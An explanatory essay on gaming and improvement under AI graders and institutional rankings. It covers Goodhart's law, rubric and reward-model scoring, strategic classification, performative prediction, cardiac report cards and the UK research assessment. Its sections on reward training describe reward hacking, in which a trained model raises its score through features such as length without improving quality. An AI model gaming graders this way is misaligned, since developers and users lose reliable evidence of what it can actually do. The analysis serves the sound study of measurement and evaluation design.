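# How People, Institutions and AI Models Adapt to AI Graders

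## Graders, scores and the behaviour they change

An AI grader is an AI system, usually a large language model, whose score or verdict has consequences for whoever produced the work. Employers have begun to use them in hiring and performance reviews, scientific conferences have tried them on papers, and AI developers use them to train other models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite scientific papers for about 25 cents each. AI reviewers then gave the papers higher marks on average, although the rewriting had added no new experiments.

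The marks stood in for the scientific worth of the papers. A measured quantity that stands in for another is a *proxy*. Test scores are a proxy for learning, and citation counts are one for influence. The *graded party* is the person, institution or AI model whose work receives the score. *Improvement* is a response to grading that raises the quality the proxy stands for, as when an author learns from a review that a control experiment is missing and runs it. *Gaming* raises the score without raising that quality. Institutions can also respond with *reorganization*, a lasting change in staff, budgets, procedures or selection made because of the grading. Reorganization can serve either improvement or gaming, since a hospital might hire nurses to bring down its infection rate or clerks to reclassify infections. It can also be hard to tell improvement from gaming in a single case, because a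 rewrite that pleases an AI reviewer may make a paper easier for people to read.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reactivity

Two laws from the 1970s describe what tends to go wrong. The first comes from Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970, Goodhart and a colleague estimated how much money British households and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank used it to argue for dropping direct limits on bank lending and steering the money supply through interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that banks, newly free to compete, bid so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. Each such loan added to the measured money supply, although nobody had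 bought anything with it.

Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the equation for broad money failed, while the one for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, held up. Goodhart concluded at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

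Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and based it on a limited set of observations. The oil shock and the property boom of the period would have disturbed the equations anyway. The law is persuasive because of the comparison between the measures that central banks chose and the ones they did not. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later entry by Goodhart, adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation they notice. The owner of an AI grader can have the same incentive.

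Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, stated two laws that later writers treat as one. The first is that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it. The second is that the more weight it carries, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrated both with clearance rates, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments under pressure to raise the rate made it inaccurate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure also distorted the justice process, because burglars could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, including some that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed they had not committed. Campbell took this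 evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

Goodhart and Campbell described different losses. Goodhart's law concerns the loss of information when a number stops predicting what it used to predict, which can happen without anyone cheating. Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself, with more distortion as more depends on the number. A conference could suffer only the first loss if all authors polished their papers in the same way, so that scores no longer separated strong papers from weak ones but the science stayed the same. It would suffer the second if authors gave up unusual projects because an AI reviewer scored them lower. Checking only whether scores still predict quality would not reveal this second loss.

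Neither law explains much about grading that works. Sociologists call the whole range of responses *reactivity*, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone evaluates, observes or measures them. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) develops the idea from media rankings of American law schools and proposes two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people treat a school as its rank suggests and the school comes to deserve the rank. The other is commensuration, which means converting different qualities to a common scale and draws attention to whatever the scale measures. Both can operate without any intent to deceive, and both can have effects that the ranking's makers wanted.

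### How a language model grades

To grade work with a language model, software sends the model the work with instructions and extracts the score from its reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, includes prompts in the usual formats. For a single score, the model writes out its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For a pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and names the better one. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the model may lack the correct information.

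Both formats fold many considerations into one output, and the reader of a bare 7, or of "B is better", cannot tell what earned it. A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the procedure out formally. The grader receives the question, the response and one criterion, and returns either a yes or no or a probability that the response meets the criterion. It repeats this for each criterion, and the software combines the verdicts:

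score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and s is the verdict on it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a physics rubric gives weight 5 to naming the right mechanism, 3 to correct units and 2 to stating the assumptions. A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7/10, or 0.7, and nothing outside the three criteria counts toward its score.

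Xie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to supply the reference verdicts for their test sets, then checked 600 of its decisions by hand. The human auditors agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by the importance of each criterion. More of the disagreements concerned soft criteria, such as completeness, specificity and clarity, than facts and hard constraints. This is good agreement, but nobody had written the responses to get high scores from GPT-4o, so the figure measures its reliability only before anyone has adapted to it.

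Graders also have habits that those they grade can learn. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for long answers and for text that resembles the grader's own. It also notes that a plain language-model grader judges how correct an answer looks without verifying anything. Newer graders can run code, search the web or call a theorem prover before they decide, so an answer that is plausible but wrong is less likely to pass where such a check exists. Grades can also depend on how the grader is set up. When Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, asked ChatGPT to grade image captions on three criteria at once, it sometimes gave the same grade and justification for several criteria, so they switched to a separate prompt for each.

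### How a score becomes reward

In the cases so far, a person or an institution receives the score and decides how to respond. When the graded party is an AI model in training, an algorithm makes the adjustment through a method called reinforcement learning. The *trained model* receives a prompt and produces several outputs, which differ because its choice of words is partly random. A grader scores each output, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the higher-scoring outputs more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many prompts.

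In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the variant that Xie and colleagues used, the push on each output depends on how its score r compares with the rest of its group:

push = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers to one question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.45 and the pushes are about −1.1, −0.2, −0.2 and +1.6. The last answer becomes markedly more likely, whether it scored 0.8 because it was right or because it was long and the grader favours length. Xie and colleagues used a small model as the rubric grader and raised a trained model's average rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a conventional large grader raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much grading time. The rubric score is a proxy, so these large gains don't by themselves show how much the model's science improved.

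Many developers take the reward from a *reward model* instead of a prompted grader. This is a model trained to predict which outputs people, or a stronger AI, prefer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the standard recipe: collect human choices between pairs of answers, attach a scoring output to a language model, and train it so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

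P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. A reward model of this kind has no written criteria for an outsider to inspect. It has learned whatever features went along with being preferred, some of which may have little to do with quality.

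*Reward hacking* is gaming by a trained model, where its reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. This doesn't require intent, because training makes any feature that reliably earns a higher score more common. Reward also rises when quality improves, so detecting reward hacking requires a separate measure of quality, such as a *reference grader*. This is a stronger or independent grader (or panel of graders) that plays no part in the reward.

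### What sets an AI grader apart from a human one

The most obvious difference between AI and human graders is price. Almog and colleagues paid 208 people to caption 20 images each, then had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade all the captions. ChatGPT's grading cost $11.67, plus a day of one researcher's time to write and run a script. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. That is roughly 0.3 cents a caption for ChatGPT and $1.56 for the students, although the students' price covers three separate readings of each caption. At ChatGPT's price, an institution can grade everything instead of a sample, return feedback at once, and pay for a second opinion. It can also start scoring work that nobody scored before. If Campbell was right that giving a measure more weight increases the pressure to corrupt it, this spreads that pressure to the newly scored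 work. These costs also don't account for changes in the work itself; participants who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote worse captions for a given length.

A graded party with access to the grader, or to a model much like it, can also submit the same work repeatedly, whereas few human reviewers would read five drafts in a day. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that puts a paper through five rounds of AI review and revision in about nine hours, for about $65, and runs new experiments between rounds. Repeated grading can therefore improve the work, but it can also teach an author what scores well with one particular grader. Keeping the best of several drafts will also raise the score even if the differences between them are noise. On one paper, the best draft raised the score from the system's own reviewer from 4 to 7, while the score from a separate AI reviewer rose only from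 5.2 to 5.8. On another, the system's own reviewer went from 5 to 6 and the separate one from 4.3 to 6.9. Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion, but comparing scores from the grader an author consulted with scores from one the author did not is a sensible check on whether the work improved.

An institution can hold a model fixed so that every applicant is graded by the same standard. Human panels are far less consistent. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which different reviewers would have decided differently on about half of the accepted papers. This noise is unfair to individuals, but it also makes it harder to learn what graders reward. A fixed model repeats its mistakes, and a trick that works on it once will probably work again. Language models are not automatically consistent, however. Almog and colleagues found that ChatGPT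 occasionally departed from the grading instructions at higher "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters into its replies, so they lowered it.

Finally, many institutions use the same few models. Baumann and colleagues borrow the term *algorithmic monoculture* for this. Human reviewers make errors too, but different people make different ones, and averaging cancels part of them. Suppose k graders have errors of equal variance, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average, as a fraction of a single grader's, is

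ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of ten graders with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single grader's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, ten graders cut it only to 0.55 of a single grader's, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. In the comparison by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. These figures suggest that AI reviewers share errors, but they don't measure how much, because they are correlations between scores rather than errors, and noise in the human scores lowers the second figure.

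When institutions share a model, one audit or repair can serve them all, but until someone finds and fixes a weakness, they all have it. Learning to flatter one human reviewer helps an author little with the next, whereas the 25-cent rewrite raised marks from reviewers built on models from two different companies. A shared model that undervalues a job applicant's honest work at one firm is likely to do the same at the next.

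## Predicting the response before the grader is switched on

How a graded party responds to a grader depends largely on how much effort or money each response takes and how much it adds to the score. The grader's owner can estimate both in advance. Economists built models of such responses to study pay, and computer scientists have adapted them to algorithms used to decide who gets loans, jobs and university places.

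### When measured and unmeasured work compete

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage when their employers could measure and reward at least part of their work. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Standardized tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and a bonus for the measured task increases the effort spent on it, partly by drawing effort away from the unmeasured one.

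If the measurement is exact, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder unmeasured work gets as the teacher does more of it. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 2, C₁₂ is 0.5 and C₂₂ is 1. The best bonus is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the employer should pay a fixed wage, even though the measured work is valuable and the measurement is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone.

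The argument holds only if teachers would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise a bonus would have no such work to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. Attention to detail is hard to measure, and if the job is worthless without it, any bonus for speed does more harm than good.

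Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model in Chinese factories. They offered workers bonuses for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers did trade quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with a flat base salary. Workers already on piece rates may have had less room to lower quality further.

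### A worked example

Suppose that a graded party chooses an amount of substance, a, and an amount of presentation, b. True quality is a alone, but presentation also affects the score:

score = a + 0.6b

cost = a²/2 + kb²/2 + 0.5ab

The squared terms make each further unit of effort harder than the last, and k sets how hard presentation is. The term 0.5ab makes each kind of work harder as the amount of the other increases, for example because both have to fit into the same week. This term makes C₁₂ equal to 0.5.

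The party picks a and b to make the score minus the cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort would add exactly as much to the cost as to the score. This gives two first-order conditions:

substance: 1 = a + 0.5b

presentation: 0.6 = kb + 0.5a

Rearranging the condition for substance gives a = 1 − 0.5b. Substituting this into the condition for presentation gives b = 0.1/(k − 0.25).

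With k = 1, the party chooses presentation b = 0.13 and substance a = 0.93, and the score is 1.01. If a writing tool halves k to 0.5, presentation rises to 0.40, substance falls to 0.80 and the score rises to 1.04. Anyone watching only the scores would see a small improvement and miss the 14% fall in quality. If the tool lowered k to 0.3, the party would put nothing into substance.

The result depends on the shared cost. Without it, the conditions are 1 = a and 0.6 = kb, so making presentation easier does not change substance. If the shared term is negative, as when writing an argument out clearly helps the author find its mistakes, making presentation easier raises quality.

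| Shared cost | k | Substance (true quality) | Presentation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5ab | 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| +0.5ab | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| none | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| none | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.72 |
| −0.5ab | 1 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 2.61 |
| −0.5ab | 0.5 | 3.20 | 4.40 | 5.84 |

The top two rows can also describe two applicants in the same round, only one of whom has the tool. The applicant with the tool submits weaker work but scores higher, so the grader ranks the two in the wrong order.

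The weight on presentation matters as much as its cost. With the positive shared cost, if the weight were 0.5 or less instead of 0.6, the party would ignore presentation and choose a = 1, with or without the tool. The owner of a rubric can set this weight directly, but the owner of a language-model grader often can't, because the model's tendency to reward polish comes from its training rather than its instructions.

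Job applications are closest to the middle rows of the table. An applicant's skill is largely settled by the time of writing, so a writing tool displaces little of it. Employers can still lose information if letters used to show who was skilled. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace. According to a summary by Stehlík (2025), also called *Making talk cheap*, employers there used to pay a premium for applications tailored to the job, and the premium disappeared after AI writing tools spread. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to an AI cover-letter tool on the same site made letters match job posts more closely and raised the chance of a callback. Weaker writers' letters improved most.

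*Labor market signals* (2026), however, found that language models improved cover letters without bringing more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. In a podcast episode on the forthcoming paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences in applicants' skill either harder or easier to see, depending on who gains most from using it.

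### Weights that make honest work pay

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can lead people to put their effort where the evaluator wants it. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 to each.

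The teacher can make studying the best choice even though cheating raises either score faster. If the test and the homework each count for half of the final grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5. Studying remains the better choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points, which is more than studying adds.

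Now suppose that cheating and copying add 5 points an hour instead of 3. One of the two pieces of work must count for at least half of the grade. Dishonest effort on that piece adds at least 2.5 points an hour to the grade, so no choice of weights can make studying the best option.

In general, whether a grader can induce the desired effort depends on how much undesired effort it takes to replace an hour of it without lowering any score. In the 3-point case, replacing an hour of study takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total. In the 5-point case, it takes 2/5 of an hour of each, or 0.8 hours in total, and the student can spend the remaining 0.2 hours raising the scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some weighted sum of the scores will induce the desired effort if the replacement takes at least as much effort as it saves, and that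 no rule that rewards higher scores will do so if it takes less.

A rubric is a weighted sum, and a more complex scoring formula would be no better in this respect. The danger is a trick that raises marks on many criteria at once. If a confident tone raises an AI grader's marks for accuracy, depth and clarity together, and takes less effort than doing the work, the grader's owner has to change what it measures, because changing the weights won't help.

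### Gaming and improvement as a formal distinction

In *Strategic Classification*, the computer scientists Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use a game to predict how people will respond to a grader. A Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant sees the rule and can change some features, though doing so reduces the Contestant's payoff. Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant will change features whenever the changes needed for acceptance reduce the payoff by less than 2.

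A Jury that knows how much it costs people to game its rule can raise the bar to compensate. Suppose that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, that admission is worth 2 to a family, and that each extra book costs 0.02. If the school asks for 101 books, almost any family can reach that number for less than 2. If it asks for 200, only families that started with more than 100 can. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but families with 101 to 199 books have to buy more for no educational purpose. The higher bar would fail if books cost some families much less than others.

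Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a near-best rule when costs are of this simple kind, and tested them on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did little gaming and the estimate of their costs was rough. For general costs, finding a near-best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that is only better than similar rules. An institution is therefore better off comparing the likely responses to a few candidate graders than searching for the ideal one.

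The Jury in this game scores people by their original features, so every change counts as manipulation. A student who reads the new books gets no credit for it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work in which one classifier can prompt both gaming and real improvement. To tell them apart, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, compare two averages:

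improvement = average true quality after people respond − average true quality had they not responded

If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. The definition concerns averages, so a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some people game it.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. Past data may show the same correlation in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect.

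Their mathematics shows that scoring only the causes of quality can rule out useful measures. An exam result doesn't cause skill, but a grader that looks only at exam results can still raise skill if studying makes those results easier to improve, as in the bottom rows of the table. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the decision-maker can learn which features matter by seeing whether outcomes change when people change a feature to please the grader.

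### When a grader learns from outcomes it helped to cause

Many owners retrain their models on new data. Suppose an employer scores applicants with a model, managers give the high scorers better projects, and the resulting performance reviews become training data for the next version. The score has helped produce the outcome it predicted. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this in 2020, called *performative prediction*. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the theory assumes the data shift smoothly when the model changes, and that it doesn't need to describe what each person wants. Its central idea is performative stability, which a model reaches when its predictions match the outcomes they bring about, so retraining no longer changes it.

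Earlier results showed that retraining settles at such a point if the model has little influence on outcomes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong influence. In the simplest version, each outcome is partly a stable signal, such as the quality of the work, and partly an effect of the current prediction:

next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

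Here α is the strength of the stable signal, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty that the developer can put on large predictions. Suppose a piece of work has quality 1, with α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0. If the first prediction is 0, retraining raises it to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.35, and it eventually settles at 0.4. If β is 1.5 instead, the predictions rise to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95 and keep growing without limit. With β still at 1.5, raising δ to 1 makes them settle at 0.4 again. The predictions settle whenever β is positive and smaller than 1 + δ. The final predictions are then proportional to quality, so they rank the work correctly.

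The ranking can go wrong when feedback is stronger for some people than for others, a case Hardt also covers. Suppose one employee's stable signal (α × quality) is 0.3 and their reviews don't depend on the score, so β is 0. A second employee's stable signal is 0.2, but their manager is easily swayed by scores, so β is 0.5. With no penalty, the predictions settle at 0.3 and 0.4, and the weaker employee ranks first. Every prediction matches the outcome that follows it, so a routine accuracy check would show no errors. The stable signal can also be something the employer doesn't want, such as managers' lasting preference for graduates of one university.

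Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback from three successive versions of a model. In the example with β = 0.5, predictions rose by 0.1 and then by 0.05. Without a penalty, the second change divided by the first equals β. The method fails if people are still learning how to respond, because the changes then reflect both the retraining and the learning.

### Questions to ask beforehand

Under these models, the owner of a grader has four things to find out. One is which scored features take little time or money to raise. For each criterion, the owner can list the ways to raise the score, how much time and money each takes, and whether it also improves quality. The 25-cent rewrite of scientific papers is the kind of method to look for. Such methods matter most when they take effort away from the work itself, or when only some of the graded parties can use them.

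It also matters who can query the grader. An applicant with access to the same commercial model can measure the 0.6 in the worked example directly by submitting two versions that differ only in presentation. Keeping the grader secret gives limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people who don't know the current rule will try to influence it anyway. If so, secrecy may make their efforts less accurate without stopping them.

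The owner should then list what is valued but unscored. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems and propose an index that developers can calculate before deployment:

scored quality: D = λ × (reward weight / true weight) + (1 − λ)

unscored quality: D = 1 − λ

Here λ is the degree to which the score, rather than the developer's real aim, drives behaviour. If λ is 0.5, a quality that the grader weights at twice its true value has an index of 1.5, and an unscored quality has an index of 0.5. Wang and Huang predict that any scored quality with an index above 1 will get too much effort. That cut-off is unreliable because effort is limited, so a quality at 1.1 can still lose effort to one at 2. The low index of unscored qualities is a more useful warning. Wang and Huang also argue that the list of qualities grows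 quickly for AI agents that use tools, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

The last question is who may leave or be excluded. Employers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model set fixed pay high enough to compensate workers for the effort and risk they impose, so nobody quits. A conference or welfare office that adds an AI grader usually offers no such compensation. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a child-welfare tool that counted a family's use of public services toward its risk score. This could lead families to avoid food stamps or public housing. In the book example, the higher threshold would likewise exclude a suitable child whose family couldn't afford more books. Retraining may not correct this, because Hardt's results cover groups that shrink in the data but not groups that disappear from it.

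### Where the models mislead

Most of these calculations assume that people know how the grader works and respond to it in the best way, but in practice people act on what they believe about it. Suppose that the party in the worked example, with k = 1, wrongly thinks that presentation counts for 1 instead of 0.6. It will choose a = 0.67 and b = 0.67. Substance falls from 0.93 to 0.67, about twice as much as when the writing tool halved the cost of presentation. A false rumour about an AI grader could therefore reduce substance more than a new tool would, and correcting the rumour might be the cheapest remedy.

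*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who only partly understand the rule, or how their own actions affect their features. Even people who are shown the full rule may not respond in the best way. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. They showed participants a truthful bar chart of an algorithm's weights, with either two or four features, and measured how far their choices were from the best ones. An institution could run a similar test on a small group of future applicants before relying on a calculation of how applicants will respond.

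In the worked example, the writing tool raises the score minus the cost by only about 0.013, which a single applicant would hardly notice. An organization that makes thousands of submissions a year could justify hiring a specialist to get the same gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do best to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and a graded institution might divide its staff the same way. Such changes can take years because they depend on budgets and vacancies. A specialist hired to polish submissions may also keep doing so after the grader stops rewarding polish.

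*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to searching for stable points at all. It argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, and that the right response is continuous institutional engagement. This is a fair criticism of anyone who does the calculation once and then leaves the grader alone. But people who monitor a grader also need to know what to look for, and they can learn this from a forecast. In the worked example, they would look for scores that rise gradually after a writing tool arrives while a reference grader's marks for substance fall.

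## What schools, hospitals, universities and local governments did under tests and rankings

Governments and magazines graded institutions for decades before AI graders appeared, so researchers have had time to see how the institutions responded. The most convincing studies use a measure of quality that those being graded didn't control, such as a second, supervised test or a patient's hospital bills from the year before an operation.

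### Cardiac surgeons and published death rates

In December 1990, New York State began to publish each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania issued similar "report cards" from that November. A plain death rate would penalize hospitals that accept the sickest patients. New York therefore collects information on about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and uses it to predict each patient's risk of dying. The adjusted figure is

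risk-adjusted mortality = statewide death rate × (hospital's actual death rate / hospital's predicted death rate)

A hospital can lower this figure by saving more lives. It can also record more illnesses, which raises the predicted death rate, or turn away patients who are sicker than their records show.

Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that risk-adjusted mortality fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and gave the programme much of the credit. Actual mortality fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Both figures can be right only if predicted mortality rose by about a third over those three years. Hannan and colleagues attributed that rise to sicker patients, but more thorough recording of the same illnesses would also have raised predicted mortality.

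Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured illness by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the year before treatment, which surgeons could not influence. They used the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. The amount of earlier care fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states, so surgeons there had moved towards healthier people. It did not fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

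Surgeons could have reason to avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment were right on average. Many surgeons perform few operations, so a handful of unlucky deaths can put one at the bottom of the list, and an unlucky year harms a surgeon's reputation more than an equally lucky year helps it. Sick patients are riskier to accept because their outcomes are less predictable.

Dranove and colleagues then followed all the heart attack patients, including those who had no surgery. Bypass operations became more common, but only among the healthier patients, who benefited slightly. The sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from 5.5%. Only one of two versions of the analysis found a significant rise in deaths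 among them. One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sicker heart attack patients reached teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

Studies of deaths after surgery can't settle the dispute, because they leave out patients whom surgeons refused. They also disagree about what would have happened without publication. One of the 27 studies reviewed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among Medicare patients in New York and by 19% nationwide. But *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that mortality fell as much in Massachusetts, which published nothing, as in New York. Risk-adjusted mortality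 in Massachusetts was 42% lower in 1994 than in 1990. A later comparison, in Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, favours reporting. New Jersey was the only region to start a programme between 1994 and 1999 and the only one where mortality fell significantly.

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparing hospitals within New York. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed hospitals after the state first named them as having unusually high mortality. In the next year these hospitals lost about 10% of their bypass patients, and their risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.82%. It stayed lower for three years. A shift to healthier patients is an unlikely explanation, since the hospitals lost healthier patients and did no fewer high-risk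 operations. Some of the fall could be regression to the mean, because a hospital named after an unlucky period will probably do better anyway. But hospitals named for unusually low mortality hardly got worse afterwards, which suggests luck was not the main cause.

It is less clear that publicity produced the gains. Campanella and colleagues describe an Ontario study in which mortality fell by 29% between the period without reports and the period when hospitals received their results in confidence. It did not fall further after the results became public. Kolstad's *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons' response to learning something new about their own performance from report cards was four times as large as their response to the profit at stake. Surgeons' departures also played a part. MDedge summarizes a study by Ashish Jha and Arnold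 Epstein in which New York surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising, while hospitals' market shares did not change.

Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and, by pooling ten of those that reported mortality, estimate that public reporting lowers the risk of death by 15%. The studies varied widely, and about half of the 27 compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, so their results also reflect general progress in medicine. Public reporting probably helped some hospitals improve, but no single percentage describes its effect.

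### Universities that chose whom to count

Every few years, panels of academics grade the research of each British university department, and the results determine a large share of public research funding. In the 2014 exercise, the Research Excellence Framework, universities could openly choose which staff to submit. League tables published the average grade, on a scale up to 4. A department with six researchers at grade 4 and four at grade 2 would average 3.2 if it submitted everyone, and 4.0 if it left out the four at grade 2. In England, leaving them out would not have reduced the department's research funding, because the formula paid nothing for work at grade 2.

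The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed Britain's Research Excellence Framework for the government in 2016 and recommended submitting all staff active in research. The 2021 exercise required universities to submit everyone with "significant responsibility for research". It also replaced the standard four publications per person with an average of 2.5, with between one and five from each person. The number of staff submitted rose from about 52,000 to about 76,000, while the number of publications fell slightly.

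The share of work in the top grade rose from 30% to 41% once weaker researchers counted, although including them might have been expected to lower average grades. Research may have improved, but the new rule also let a department submit five papers from its strongest researcher and one from its weakest, so departments could select papers instead of people. Universities could still influence who counted by changing contracts, and the number of academics on teaching-only contracts rose in the years before the 2021 exercise. Growing student numbers may explain part of that rise.

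The exercises also created permanent work. Universities appointed people to manage submissions, run internal mock assessments and write case studies documenting research's effect outside academia. An official evaluation put the total cost of the 2014 exercise at about £246 million, and universities bore nearly all of it. The grades don't reflect this kind of reorganization, and the staff appointed to do this work have a reason to want the exercise to continue.

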